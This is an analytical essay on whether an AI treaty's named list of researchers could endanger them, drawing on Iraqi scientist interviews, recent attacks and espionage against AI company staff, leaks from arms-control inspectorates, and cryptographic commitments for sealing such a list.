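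The pressure also damaged Iraq's own case. People who had destroyed weapons in 1991 could have helped show that the weapons no longer existed, but Blix wanted evidence from people "who are not subjected to intimidation". Inspectors could not easily tell whether a witness speaking in front of a minder was telling the truth or repeating an official lie.

### Attacks on scientists after the invasion

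It was still not safe for witnesses to talk after Saddam's government fell. In June 2003 Blix hoped that they "should no longer be inhibited", according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003). But in his October statement to Congress, Kay said that many of the Iraqis his team spoke to had reported threats and open intimidation. Attackers had also struck the team's facilities or staff three times in September.

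The next day Kay told reporters about two shootings in Baghdad. Zakaria (2003), in *Two Iraqi WMD Scientists Shot for Helping U.S*, reports that one scientist was killed outside his apartment by a single shot to the back of the head, hours after he met a member of Kay's team. Another, whom Kay described as especially helpful, survived six gunshot wounds. The Christian Science Monitor's *WMD questions linger* also mentions both men.

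Kay believed the men were attacked because they had cooperated, and the timing of the first shooting supports him. But Baghdad was violent in 2003, and the reports do not identify the attackers. They could have been former officials protecting secrets, or insurgents punishing people who worked with the Americans. Kay's statement to Congress also records the death of another scientist, a senior nuclear official, but he died in April during an attempt to drive through a Coalition roadblock, not in an attack for talking.

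No known evidence shows that anyone used the December 2002 list to find either of the men who were shot, or to harm anyone on it. It is unclear whether the two men were even listed. The attackers may have learned of the first man's meeting without an official document, by watching Kay's team or the man's home. Someone could still have misused the list without leaving a trace, since the Iraqi government had its own copy and many of its records disappeared in the looting after the invasion.

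### How a request singles someone out

A personnel declaration can help a government watch its weapons scientists even when, as in Iraq, it already knows who they are. To write one, officials have to collect names from different laboratories, universities and army units, including the names of people who left years ago. This gives them a single list of everyone whom inspectors might approach. They can then warn these people, move them into guarded housing or make them sign a pledge before any inspector arrives.

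The government learns much more when inspectors request an interview. They have chosen one person from a list of several hundred, perhaps because a document mentions that person or a foreign service recommended them. Officials can ask the scientist afterwards what the inspectors wanted to know. If the scientist agrees to a private meeting, the government also learns that they were willing to speak without officials listening.

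Inspectors' actions after an interview can put a scientist in even more danger. American officials hoped that someone would reveal a hidden weapons site, which inspectors could then search at once. But if inspectors had interviewed only one engineer that week, Iraqi officials would have known whom to blame. To protect the engineer, inspectors could wait or search several other sites first, but the delay would give the government time to move the weapons.

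American officials suggested summoning scientists in large batches to hide which ones mattered. They thought perhaps 100 scientists knew Saddam's secrets. The next table compares four ways of choosing whom to invite, assuming that these 100 were among the 3,500 people in UNSCOM's files and that ten teams each held two interviews a day.

| Whom inspectors invite | How many of the 100 they meet | Chance that an invited person is one of the 100 | Days needed |
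|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 100 | 100 | 100% | 5 |
| The 100 and 900 others chosen at random | 100 | 10% | 50 |
| 1,000 people chosen entirely at random | About 29 | 3% | 50 |
| All 3,500 | 100 | 3% | 175 |

If inspectors invite only the 100, anyone who sees an invitation knows that its recipient matters. Adding 900 other people hides the 100 quite well from a neighbour, a violent group or a junior minder. It hides them less well from the government, which may know which scientists hold the secrets. An honest lottery would have picked about 29 of the 100, so if all of them received invitations, senior officials would realise that the inspectors had good intelligence and might look for the person who had supplied it.

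Choosing everyone by lottery avoids this, because the invitations do not depend on what the inspectors know. However, the inspectors miss about 71 of the 100 people they most want to meet. They could reach some of them by repeating the lottery, and the government could never be sure that a particular scientist would not be chosen.

If inspectors interview everyone, they miss nobody and an invitation doesn't single anyone out. But at 20 interviews a day, interviewing everyone in Iraq's case would have taken 175 days, and the inspections lasted only 16 weeks. Inspectors could have interviewed the 393 people on Iraq's first list for UNMOVIC in about 20 days, but only by relying on the government's choice of whom to include.

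Inspectors would have to treat scientists equally in the interviews as well as in the invitations. If scientists can choose whether to bring a minder, those who come alone stand out, so every interview would have to be private. The interviews would also have to last about the same time. In Baghdad, the professor's meeting took a little over an hour and the senior scientist's about four, and any official waiting outside could have drawn conclusions from the difference.

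Even then, second meetings could expose the scientists who had given useful information. Suppose inspectors question 400 people for two hours each, and three of them say something important. If the inspectors call back only those three, they undo the protection that the first round provided, so they would also have to call back several dozen others who had told them nothing useful.

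## How exposed AI researchers already are

Few people outside Iraq's government, apart from inspectors with old files, knew who its weapons scientists were. AI researchers often sign their work and their employers publish it, so a treaty list would reveal less about them to an attacker. It would add little about the well-known heads of the largest AI companies, but more about an engineer who joined last year and may appear in no public document except a list of two hundred names at the end of a technical report.

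### What a laboratory's papers reveal

The best test so far of how much public records reveal about AI researchers concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model unsettled technology markets in January 2025. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of academic research, to look up the 223 people credited on the company's five papers. They could review 211 of them, and for 201 they found the universities and employers each had been linked to over the years.

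Zegart and Johnston found that 111 of the 201 researchers they studied had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, while 49 had spent time at an American one. The study names some of these people and lists their moves between countries in order. Its purpose was to show how China trains its talent, but a foreign intelligence service could use it to find people who had lived abroad and might still have friends there.

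DeepSeek's papers also sorted the staff by function and rank. The paper on its V3 model separated 148 people in research and engineering from those who labelled data or worked on business and compliance. The R1 paper marked 18 of its 194 contributors as "core". Four of those 18 were also the only core contributors to an earlier paper, and had worked on all five papers. By crediting its staff this way, DeepSeek also gave outsiders a rough ranking of their importance.

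In June 2026, Stanford's Hoover Institution published *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, in which Johnston and Zegart added two newer papers to their analysis. The number of authors had grown to 356, so DeepSeek had itself published more than 130 new names in about a year. But Johnston and Zegart knew the affiliations of only 271 of the 356 (76%), compared with 90% in their first study. Many of the newcomers may be too early in their careers to have much of a public record. An official list would reveal more about them than about the 31 people who appear on all seven papers.

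American companies publish similar lists. Zegart and Johnston compared DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people named in OpenAI's report on its o1 model. The OpenAI authors had an average of 4,403 citations but a median of only 338. A small number of very well-known scientists raised the average, and most of the people on the list were much less well known.

This kind of reconstruction produces errors. Fifteen of the DeepSeek authors appeared to hold current posts in the United States, including at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, but some of these are probably different people with the same names. The study identifies one author only by an initial and a very common surname, and credits that person with ties to an American university over fifteen years. A historian of science can tolerate a few such errors, but an attacker who relied on the same records might target the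 wrong person. An official declaration would correct the attacker's mistake.

### What the papers leave out

A paper describes finished work, and by the time it appears a contributor may have moved to another project or company. It also leaves out people whose work their employer wants to keep secret. Professional networking sites such as LinkedIn fill some of the gaps, because users list their job title, employer and city. But someone in a sensitive job can describe it vaguely or delete the profile.

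A treaty declaration would be designed to fill these gaps. Inspectors would want it to be current and to cover people based on the restricted work they do or could do, whether or not they have published.

| Detail | What outsiders can usually find | What a named declaration would add |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Authors of published papers and model reports | People with no publications, and certainty that a record belongs to the right person |
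| Employer | Often available, sometimes out of date | The present employer |
| Seniority | A rough guide from "core contributor" labels and citations | The state's own description of the post |
| Current project | Little, unless the person talks about it | At least the restricted field, and perhaps the team |
| Home address | Addresses for some executives; nothing in the papers | Nothing, unless the agreement asks for it |
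| Travel | Conference appearances | Nothing, unless the agreement tracks whereabouts |

The version of Article IX that tracks researchers' whereabouts would fill in much of the last two rows.

### Threats and attacks since late 2025

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. WIRED's report, *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, quotes an internal message claiming that a man formerly associated with the protest group StopAI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". He had been to the company's premises before and, according to Wilkins in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, had reportedly gone missing.

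A more serious attack followed on 10 April 2026. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, alleges that a man from Texas threw a petrol bomb at two neighbouring houses belonging to the chief executive of an AI company at about 3:37 a.m. The top of a driveway gate caught fire, but nobody reported an injury. At about 5 a.m. the man reached the company's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. The complaint does not name the victims, but Sam Altman and OpenAI confirmed they were the targets, according to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026).

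Police found a document on the suspect, who was 20. According to Villalobos, it listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be board members and chief executives of AI companies, and investors. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California adds in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that in the document he called for killing AI executives and investors and asked others to join him. He had already e-mailed a version to people at his former college that day.

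Nothing in the complaint suggests that he used an official record, and it does not establish where the addresses came from, whether they were homes or offices, or whether they were correct. If the allegations are true, a young man with a part-time job at a pizzeria compiled a targeting list of the industry's leaders by himself. A treaty list would not have helped him much with those leaders, but it might have helped him with their staff, because the groups Villalobos describes do not include ordinary researchers.

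The following month, the suspect pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges. One of the attempted murder charges concerns a security guard at the house, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) quotes his lawyer, who blamed a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm". The judge ordered an evaluation.

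Days after the petrol bomb, gunfire struck Altman's home (Barr, 2026, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*, ABC News). Police arrested two other people, who have also pleaded not guilty. It is unclear whether the shooting had anything to do with AI.

Threats have reached people well below the chief executives. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation, drew on records of several San Francisco police responses to threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. In April a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to mutilate employees' children. On 15 April another man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a specific executive was "going to be killed". He claimed to be delivering a warning, and the encounter ended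 without violence or an arrest.

Companies have responded by spending more on protection. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) puts the cost of guarding executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors in the millions of dollars. To make staff harder to recognise, OpenAI asks employees not to wear clothes with its logo outside the office, and Anthropic has banned almost all branded merchandise and reminds staff to hide their badges, according to World Journal's *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」*, a Chinese-language article based on a New York Post report.

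These precautions make sense if the danger is that a stranger will connect a face with an employer. In most reported threats, people seem to have chosen a company and then gone to its office or threatened its staff in general. A leaked declaration would give them the names of the company's employees, and hiding a badge would no longer help much.

### Bribery and blackmail of insiders

Spies usually want a researcher's cooperation. World Journal reports that OpenAI trains employees to watch for people who may eavesdrop in cafés, offer bribes or start a romantic relationship to get information. It also repeats a Wall Street Journal account of a stranger, reportedly a spy, who chatted with an OpenAI employee at a San Francisco playground and then turned the conversation to the employee's work.

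In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI companies were hiring former American intelligence staff to counter foreign espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and quotes the head of Strider, who thinks states target large technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider sells intelligence about this kind of espionage, so it benefits when companies take the threat seriously.

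In the clearest recent case, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, in October 2026 and charged him with hiding a recorder in a conference room that executives used. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes a court filing in which prosecutors say he used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and searched for the OpenAI officials most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charges are unproven, and none of this establishes that the Saudi government was behind the recording.

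If the allegations are true, the engineer had to search inside the company for details of travel and responsibilities, which suggests they were not available outside it. His search also shows that a laboratory's own computers already hold much of what a personnel declaration would contain, and more. Five people familiar with OpenAI told reporters that staff had complained for years about how much information employees could see. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to its security infrastructure.

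A treaty list would therefore be one of several copies of this information, and others might be easier to steal. But an inspectorate would hold in one place what a thief would otherwise have to steal from every laboratory separately.

There is much less public evidence of blackmail than of friendly approaches, though people who give in to blackmail have good reason to keep quiet about it. Recruiters for foreign intelligence services are also harder to spot in AI than in weapons work. A warhead designer should be alarmed by a job offer from a foreign investor, but a well-regarded AI researcher may regularly receive such offers from legitimate companies. With an official list, a foreign service could send offers only to the people whose knowledge it wanted, and most of those offers would look like normal recruitment.

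### China's restrictions on travel

China has tightened its control over AI researchers. GZERO Media (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and other technology centres were warning leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States, though there was no formal ban. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal important information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations.

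By May 2026 travel advice had become a requirement for some people. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad if the state considered them strategically important. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that top researchers were also being asked to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek. Both accounts rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

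The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* gives data leaks, technology theft and talent poaching as the reasons for the earlier advice. Fear of foreign detention could justify keeping researchers at home for their own protection, but fear of poaching means the state also wants to stop them from leaving for better jobs. A researcher who has handed over a passport cannot easily tell which concern matters more, and cannot travel even if they judge the risk differently.

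To decide who needs permission to travel, Chinese officials must already have some way of identifying strategically important researchers, so Beijing would probably learn little about who they are from a personnel declaration. Interview requests would still reveal which researchers the inspectors found interesting, as in Iraq. Foreign governments would learn more from a declaration. If Chinese officials fear that the United States might detain their experts, they have a reason to resist giving Washington a list of the most valuable ones.

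The restrictions would also make it harder for inspectors to interview people safely, because interviews in a neutral country would need approval from the same government the scientists might be afraid to criticise. The updated Hoover study found that 80 of DeepSeek's authors had at some point been linked to an American institution, so many of those affected may have colleagues abroad whom they can no longer visit freely.

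### Disputed deaths of AI specialists

In June 2026 Iranian state media suggested that Israel had killed Ali Ehsanian, an Iranian AI researcher who had died in Nice, France. Press TV's *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France* (2026) presents his death as part of a long Israeli campaign against Iranian science. Ben Ari (2026), writing for the Israeli outlet Ynet in *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'*, dates the death to 28 March, while Iran's foreign ministry placed it in April.

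French authorities had announced no cause for Ehsanian's death and no suspicion of a crime when the accusation spread. Elbalad News, an Egyptian outlet, said the accusation was unsupported by evidence and that France had not commented on it. Ehsanian had a doctorate in electrical engineering from the Sorbonne and, according to Iranian reports, had worked with Iran's Defence Ministry during his military service between 2018 and 2020. That history might have interested an intelligence service, but it is not evidence that one killed him. Until French investigators publish a finding, his death cannot be counted as an attack on an AI researcher.

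Iranian state media also include AI among the fields of the scientists who died in the wars of 2025 and 2026. Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026) honours them for contributions to fields including nuclear technology and AI. Independent evidence supports only a small part of this. The AI specialist counted among the dead of June 2025 may not have been a target, and the Israeli army's list included only people it linked to the nuclear project. Other AI specialists may well have died, but there is no good evidence that Israel targeted anyone for their work on AI.

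### Compared with weapons scientists

AI researchers are easier to identify than weapons scientists because they often put their names on the work that makes them valuable. Most of the Iranian scientists killed in 2025 had university posts and public careers, but a foreign intelligence service still had to discover what they did for the weapons programme. The contributor list in a model report shows what an AI researcher worked on. Many AI researchers also live in ordinary neighbourhoods without guards. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows $2.7 million spent on personal security for staff, including its chief executive, which would be too little to protect everyone who works there.

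AI researchers also face a kind of attacker that secret weapons laboratories seldom do. People who believe that AI will destroy humanity, or who resent its effect on their jobs and rents, can find AI companies' offices on a map. Some may act alone, with no training and little planning, and they are less likely than a government to be deterred by the prospect of retaliation.

A foreign state has less reason to kill an AI researcher than to kill a bomb designer. Hundreds of people at several competing companies understand how to build frontier models, and staff move between them, so one death would probably delay the work only briefly. A rival would gain more by recruiting a researcher or stealing a copy of a model. No public evidence shows that any government has killed someone for work on frontier AI.

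That could change under the agreement that would create the list. AI research is lawful today, and companies have reasons to advertise who does it. If states banned research towards superintelligence, a government that suspected a rival of cheating might regard the rival's remaining experts much as Israel regarded Iran's nuclear scientists. Companies would also publish fewer model reports, so the public record would slowly go out of date. A well-informed state might learn little about the leading researchers from the first official list, but a list updated five years later could be the only reliable guide to where they had gone.

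## Whether an inspectorate can keep names secret

If a treaty list became the only reliable guide to a country's AI researchers, their safety would depend partly on how well the inspectors guarded it. Governments have gathered intelligence through existing inspectorates, hackers have stolen data from one, and journalists have often read their confidential reports. But many accusations against the inspectorates remain unproven, and only one of the confirmed breaches exposed a list of people.

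### American spying through UNSCOM

In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM, the UN commission then disarming Iraq, to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this information had helped it choose targets for air strikes the month before. The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. At UNSCOM's request, the United States had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. American officials gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the parts of these messages that concerned disarmament, and kept the rest.

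Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that officials described the intelligence as a byproduct of the inspectors' mission and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. The officials blamed Iraq, because the same organisations hid its weapons and protected Saddam. Names could likewise serve two purposes if the scientists inspectors wanted to question also worked on their country's lawful defences.

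The evidence for a second operation is less certain. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and in March 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through relay stations. Gellman (1999), in the Washington Post, reported that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas inside to pick up ordinary Iraqi army communications. His unnamed sources said that American officials had told neither Butler nor his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus. The officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but went ahead because they thought the stakes were high and discovery was unlikely.

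Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relays apart and should have found the antennas. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged US intelligence gathering but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been told. The Americans may also have attracted other spies. Gellman writes that an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed coded transmissions from the UN's offices and reported them to Tehran, and that British intelligence intercepted the report.

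None of these accounts mentions UNSCOM's files on Iraqi scientists. But the commission depended on people and equipment lent by governments, and a government that hid antennas in a relay could as easily have asked a technician to copy a file. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that in March 1999 a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan. That would make it harder for a government to place its own staff in an inspectorate, though it could still recruit someone who already worked there.

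### The addresses stolen from the IAEA

The only confirmed theft of a list of people was from the IAEA. In November 2012, hackers calling themselves Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 scientists associated with the agency and urged them to call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear work. An IAEA spokesperson confirmed the information came from an old server the agency had already shut down, according to DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012).

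The hackers added that they could not guarantee the safety of the information if there were another "motorbike & magnet bomb cocktail", a reference to how attackers had killed scientists in Tehran. They also threatened to publish the whereabouts and personal details of everyone on the list, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog by specialists in the field. Its writer recognised nobody on the list and looked some of them up. Most seemed to work with a unit that handles atomic and molecular data and to have no connection with weapons or inspections.

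Reuters' *Hackers didn't steal sensitive nuclear information* reported that Yukiya Amano, then the head of the IAEA, said he was confident that the hackers had not stolen information from inspections, though he admitted the agency did not know everything about the incident. He said the theft had happened several months earlier, so a thief who wanted to use the addresses quietly would have had that long to do it. The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have 'Confidential' IAEA Information* reported that the hackers then published more data, which they said proved they could reach "highly sensitive information", and that the agency declined to comment.

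The theft shows how an ordinary address list can endanger the people on it. These scientists had not been chosen for their knowledge of weapons, but the hackers still put them in danger because the agency had their details on a computer it no longer used. The theft does not show that anyone could have broken into the agency's inspection files, which it may have protected better.

### Leaked reports and disputed leaks

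The IAEA sends its reports on Iran to many governments, and the press often reads them at once. In February 2026 the agency circulated a confidential report to its member states. Associated Press journalists saw it on a Friday and published its main findings that day in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Journalists do not normally identify who shows them such papers, and the source could be an official of any government that received one.

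Iran has complained for two decades about leaks from the IAEA. In a February 2021 letter, which the agency published as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran's ambassador recalled a 2005 complaint that Western media had always obtained the agency's reports before its governing board met to discuss them. He partly blamed GovAtom, the website through which member states receive documents. By his count it had more than 1,000 users, including diplomats who had left their posts but still had working accounts. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) that in November 2026 an Iranian spokesman called the early leaks an intentional flaw in the agency's management. Iran has good evidence that the reports leak but lacks good evidence that the agency intends them to.

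Other cases are harder to judge because several parties held the same information. In July 2016 a news agency described a document about Iran's plans for advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (Davenport, 2016) reports that Iran asked the IAEA to review how it gave experts access to secret information, and that the IAEA denied leaking anything. An American spokesman said that the six governments that had negotiated the nuclear deal with Iran had also reviewed the plans. The leak could therefore have come from a government or from Iran itself.

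In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current head, said that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents some years before. He was referring to a report to member states that claimed "conclusive evidence", according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). If he is right, Iran's access to these documents could be as dangerous for its scientists as a leak to a foreign enemy, because the documents might record which people the inspectors wanted to question or what an earlier witness had told them.

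That same month, Iran claimed that the IAEA had secretly given scientists' names to Israel. This remains unproven. Iran's intelligence minister later claimed to have obtained the names, addresses and professional ties of 189 Israeli experts, and said that Israel had spied on the IAEA, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. He did not say that the 189 names came from the agency. If his claim is true, Iran acquired its own targeting list without help from inspectors.

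The disputes of 2026 are partly about what counts as a leak. In March, Grossi told journalists that a new enrichment plant lay underground at Isfahan and that his inspectors had not visited it, according to Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*. Iran's diplomats called this an unauthorised disclosure that broke the country's safeguards agreement, according to Mehr News' *Iran slams Grossi's remarks as violation of safeguards deal*. In September, Iran alleged that earlier breaches of confidentiality had helped saboteurs attack its nuclear facilities, according to *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026) by IRNA, Iran's state news agency.

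| Incident | What got out | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Radio interception with UNSCOM, 1990s | Messages of Iraq's security services | The US government confirmed it |
| Hidden antennas in UNSCOM's relays, from 1996 | Iraqi army communications | Unnamed officials described it; the government would not comment |
| Theft from an IAEA server, 2012 | Contact details of more than 100 experts | The IAEA confirmed it |
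| Iran's centrifuge plans, 2016 | A document about future enrichment | A leak of some kind; the IAEA denied being the source |
| IAEA papers in Iranian hands, before 2025 | Highly confidential documents | The IAEA claims conclusive evidence |
| Names of Iranian scientists passed to Israel | Names | Iran alleges it without published proof |
| Report to IAEA member states, February 2026 | The report's findings | The news story is the proof; the source is unknown |
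| Information used for sabotage | Details of nuclear facilities | Iran alleges it |

### Confidentiality rules

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, both have strict confidentiality rules on paper. For the OPCW, most of these rules are in the convention's Confidentiality Annex, which the organisation publishes as the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*.

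The first safeguard is classification. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) classifies sensitive information as restricted, protected or highly protected, depending on whether disclosure would be harmful, substantially damaging or seriously damaging. Possible harm to "any national of a State Party" counts as well as harm to the state, so the danger to a scientist would be a reason to classify a list. A state chooses the level for information it supplies, and the classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit.

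A high classification does not prevent information from being shared, however. The annex requires the OPCW to send member states the declarations they need to be sure that others are complying, including highly protected ones. Under the same rule, a list of personnel would go to many governments, including any that wanted to harm the people on it. An agreement on AI would have to exempt such lists from routine sharing, which Article X of the draft AI treaty would not do.

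Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, OPCW staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work. The annex also requires the organisation to store information, as far as it can, in a form that does not directly identify the facility concerned. Inspectors could likewise file scientists under code numbers and keep the key elsewhere. The IAEA's agreement with Iran contains a similar need-to-know rule, but it allows the agency to give its board whatever information is necessary. Another IAEA safeguards text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), allows staff to pass secrets only to the Director General and to colleagues he has authorised.

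An inspectorate can also protect information by leaving it where it is. OPCW inspectors can lock up photographs, plans and other papers at a site if they need them only for that site. Under its agreement with the IAEA, Iran can ask the agency's staff to examine particularly sensitive design information on Iranian premises instead of sending them a copy. An inspector could likewise read a list of scientists in a locked room at a laboratory and leave without it.

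The rules also cover the people who handle secrets. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the annex also forbids them from ever disclosing what they learned. IAEA staff also remain bound to secrecy after they leave. According to the Iranian letter, departing staff must affirm that they have no confidential safeguards documents.

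An OPCW employee who breaks these rules faces disciplinary action, and in serious cases the Director-General can waive the employee's immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission hears disputes between a state and the organisation. Iran has proposed something similar for the IAEA. But under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a scientist's family could not expect compensation from it if an employee sold the scientist's address.

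### What the rules would have stopped

Staff rules would probably have helped UNSCOM most, because American intelligence would have found it harder to hide anything in the relays if UN employees had built them. Thirty days' notice would have helped less, because Iraq could not have told from a staff list who worked for an intelligence service. Penalties would not have worried technicians who were following their own government's orders and could go home.

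| Safeguard | Breach it might have stopped | Breach it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Classification alone | None of those above | The leak of February 2026, from a report already marked confidential |
| Need-to-know access | Early leaks of board reports, if far fewer people received them | The theft of 2012, because a hacker does not ask for permission |
| Leaving papers in the host state | A theft from the inspectorate's computers | Eavesdropping by inspectors' equipment inside the country |
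| Vetted staff of the inspectorate's own | The hidden antennas, if Gellman's account is right | A leak by a government that had received the information lawfully |
| Penalties | A leak by an employee who feared getting caught | A hacker, or a government using its own agents |

The 2012 theft had a simpler remedy. The agency had closed the server but left data on it, so a rule that staff delete personal details when a task ends would have given the thieves less to take. If they got in before the server closed, the remedy was better security. Keeping personal details for a long time is particularly dangerous for scientists, who may work for another thirty years after their names are first recorded.

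Leaving the list in the host state protects people from thieves abroad, but it helps the state watch the inspectors. Officials could note which pages the inspectors read and how long they spent on each. It is unclear how Iran obtained the agency's papers, so outsiders cannot judge which rule would have prevented the loss. But an inspector who carries papers or a laptop into a country gives its security services a chance to obtain them that they would not have if the papers stayed in Vienna.

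All these rules assume that the inspectorate has a readable list of names. It would be safer if the inspectors had nothing readable.

### Sealing a declaration

A state can commit itself to a declaration without showing it to anyone. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes such a system for North Korea, which had refused to hand over a list of its nuclear sites. The country would commit to the whole list at the start of negotiations and reveal it one site at a time as talks advanced, without being able to alter it.

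The system depends on a hash function, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different string. Nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same string or, if the text is unpredictable enough, work back from the string to the text. A state that publishes the hash of a document commits itself to the document while keeping it secret. When it later releases the text, anyone can hash it and check whether the strings match.

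One hash for the whole declaration would force the state to reveal all of it or nothing. Philippe and colleagues therefore use a hash tree. Suppose a declaration has four entries, A, B, C and D. The state hashes each of them, then hashes the results in pairs:

- left = H(H(A), H(B))
- right = H(H(C), H(D))
- root = H(left, right)

H stands for the hash function. The state hands over only the root. To open entry D later, it supplies the text of D, the hash of C and the string called "left". Inspectors hash D, combine it with the hash of C to get "right", and combine that with "left". If the result equals the root, D was in the original declaration. The inspectors learn nothing useful about A, B or C.

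The root for North Korea's entire programme would be short enough, the authors wrote, for diplomats to bring to the table on a piece of paper. To let the country prove that a place was not on its list, they divided the map into a grid of 151,200 points and gave each point its own position in the tree, although they expected only 100 to 200 sites. If American officials suspected a certain valley, they could give its coordinates, and North Korea would open that position to show either a declared site or a blank. If it was blank, inspectors would visit the valley.

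Each entry could also have layers. In the paper's example, the outer layer gives the type of facility and its location, and contains the hash of an inner layer with the number of warheads and missiles. The state can open the outer layer without opening the inner one. The state also includes a random number chosen by the other side, which proves that it made the commitment after receiving the number.

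Others have developed the idea since. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a state that promises to limit its missiles and periodically proves that some of its silos are empty. Public random numbers determine which silos are checked, so the state cannot pick convenient ones, and satellites photograph them. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state prove that hidden data meet a condition, such as a numerical limit, without revealing the data.

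### Sealing a list of scientists

Philippe and colleagues wrote about sites, but they thought their method would suit any agreement that requires states to share sensitive information. The following example, which is not theirs, applies it to people. Suppose a state has 2,000 covered personnel.

1. The state writes an entry for each person, with a name, date of birth, employer and post.
2. It adds a different random number of 256 binary digits to each entry and hashes the two together. The result is the commitment to that person.
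3. It shuffles the commitments and places them in a tree with 2,048 positions, the nearest power of two. The remaining 48 positions hold blanks, which it opens at once so that inspectors know how many people it has declared.
4. It gives the inspectorate the root, which takes up 64 characters, and keeps the entries and the random numbers.
5. When inspectors challenge the state about a person, it opens that person's entry by handing over the text, the random number and the hashes needed to rebuild the root.

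Because 2,048 is 2 to the 11th power, there are 11 steps from an entry to the root, and a proof needs 11 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total 352 bytes, less than a short e-mail. A proof for a list of 4,000 people would need only one more hash.

The random number in step 2 keeps the list secret. Without it, an attacker could collect the names of everyone who might be on the list, hash each one and look for matches. An ordinary computer can hash more than a million short texts a second, so it would get through 100,000 names in under a second. Adding a date of birth would not help much. If each candidate might have been born on any of about 18,000 days, there would be 1.8 billion combinations, which would take about half an hour to hash.

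The attacker could also check guesses against a commitment, since each time the state opens an entry, it reveals the commitment next to it in the tree. If that commitment contained only a name, opening one person's entry could expose a colleague. The random number prevents this, because the attacker would have to guess it along with the name, and it has more possible values than any computer could try. Philippe and colleagues likewise say that a hash hides its contents only if those contents are sufficiently random, and a name alone is not random enough.

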